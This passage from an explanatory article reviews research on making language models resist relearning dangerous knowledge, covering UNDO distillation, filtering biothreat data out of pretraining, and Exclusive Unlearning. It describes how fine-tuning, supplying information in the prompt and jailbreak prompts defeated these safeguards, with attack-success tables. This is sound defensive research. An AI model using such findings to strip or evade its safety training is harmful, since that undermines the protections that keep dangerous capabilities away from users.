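With α = 0.6, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains some noise. Larger values of α gave more protection but needed more repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

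The results were less impressive on a more realistic model, Gemma-2-2B. UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP material, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and retained ability. Lee and colleagues think the results were weaker because they did too little repair, distilling on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining used. A large developer could afford to distil on more, but this experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

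### Leaving the material out of pretraining

Filtering the data before pretraining avoids the need to unlearn. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and removed documents related to biological threats. They used a keyword list to pick out suspicious documents and, in one version, removed them all, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They also built a second stage in which a small classifier reads the suspicious documents and restores the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation for training, and they saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

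The researchers then attacked the models by training them on up to 305 million tokens of biology text related to the removed material, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected after pretraining with methods such as circuit breakers. Even ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores.

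This is compatible with Rosati and colleagues' table, even though their filtered model passed 60% after 126 steps at the higher learning rate, because O'Brien and colleagues used versions of the test that make guessing harder. O'Brien and colleagues' *unfiltered* model had reached only about 50% on the public version, so the attack must have taught Rosati and colleagues' model new facts or better ways of guessing, beyond recovering what filtering had removed. Their result is still a warning that filtering doesn't stop someone from teaching a model the subject.

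Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. When a prompt included the relevant scientific abstract, the filtered models could answer questions about it almost as well as unfiltered models. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, and the combination resisted other attacks better than either method alone. But none of the models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with putting the information in the prompt.

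O'Brien and colleagues also tried a form of substitute answer. They had another model rewrite the biology documents with false information and mixed the results into the last part of pretraining. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often *raised* the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

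Filtering adds little work only if a developer is about to train a model anyway. Applying it to an existing model means repeating pretraining. Developers must also be able to recognise the documents that teach the harm. This is feasible for specialised virology, but much less feasible for persuasion or fraud, which a model can learn from ordinary novels, news and email.

### Forgetting everything except one subject

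In April 2026, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, proposed listing what a model should keep instead of what it should forget. Their loss is

L = λ · E_model[log π(x)] − (1 − λ) · E_kept[log π(x)]

Minimising L lowers the likelihood of text the model writes and raises the likelihood of the text to keep, such as medical questions and answers. The method therefore uses a negative gradient, but it needs no harmful examples. Lowering the likelihood of the model's own text in this way is equivalent to pushing its predictions towards a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely.

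The sign of the push on a particular output depends on how likely that output already is. In a model with independent logits, the exact gradient of the forgetting term changes each logit in proportion to

−π(v) · (log π(v) + H)

where H is the entropy. Likely outputs fall and unlikely ones rise. In the earlier example with three possible answers, one step would raise the phishing email from 1% to about 1.08%, on its way to a third. The method is safer on real text because a language model chooses tokens, not whole answers. If 100,000 tokens are equally likely at every position, the chance of writing any particular ten-token phrase is 10⁻⁵⁰. The result is gibberish, and the researchers' system detects it and returns a fixed refusal.

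They compared this with several alternatives that also trained on medical data. The table gives attack success rates for 100 harmful questions, each combined with 20 jailbreak prompts that were not in the training data.

| Training | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | OLMo-2-1B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 18.1% | 14.2% | 29.2% |
| Medical data only | 48.6% | 60.3% | 39.2% | 45.9% |
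| Medical data and DPO | 6.7% | 3.5% | 20.8% | 28.6% |
| Medical data and gradient ascent | 21.0% | 25.5% | 22.5% | 42.1% |
| Exclusive Unlearning | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Gradient ascent on 40,000 harmful examples reduced the success rate of plain harmful questions to zero on all four models. But jailbreaks still worked 21–42% of the time, and on three models they worked more often than before gradient ascent. Sasaki and colleagues explain that gradient ascent affected the region of the models' hidden states where plain harmful requests lie, but jailbreak prompts moved those requests towards the region of ordinary text, where some escaped its effect. Exclusive Unlearning covers that region as well.

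This seems to conflict with the wide generalisation that Zhang and colleagues reported from only 100 harmful questions. Part of the difference may come from the tests. Sasaki and colleagues took their harmful questions from other collections and used 20 jailbreak prompts, while Zhang and colleagues used ten handwritten ones plus automated attacks. The training also differed. Zhang and colleagues' method used an NPO-style penalty and also trained on refusals and general conversations, while the gradient ascent runs had no refusals and kept only one subject.

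The subject the model is trained to retain appears to matter a great deal. When Sasaki and colleagues repeated the experiment with mathematics instead of medicine, the same gradient ascent method left attack success at 0.6% on Llama-3.2-1B and 0% on OLMo-2-1B, though it was still 10.7% on Llama-3.2-3B. One possible reason is that jailbreaks, which are mostly ordinary prose, resemble medical conversations more than they resemble equations, so training to keep medical answers protects some of the harmful ones. The experiments don't test this directly. They show that unlearning a list of harmful examples can generalise well or badly depending on what else is in the training data, and neither study supports a general rule.

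Exclusive Unlearning achieves its low attack rates by making the model useless for most tasks outside its specialism. After medical training, OLMo-2-7B's average score on medical multiple-choice questions fell only from 51% to 48%, but its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 0.4%. That loss may be acceptable in a hospital's specialised assistant, but not in a general one.

The forgetting was also easy to reverse. Fine-tuning a model on just 400 ordinary instructions raised attack success to about 40%. The researchers also failed to get a robust specialist by training a randomly initialised model only on the material they wanted to keep. That model never learned to write properly and scored almost zero. A model trained from scratch needs a broad supply of harmless text, which Lee and colleagues' student models got from a teacher model and O'Brien and colleagues' models got from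 filtered pretraining data.
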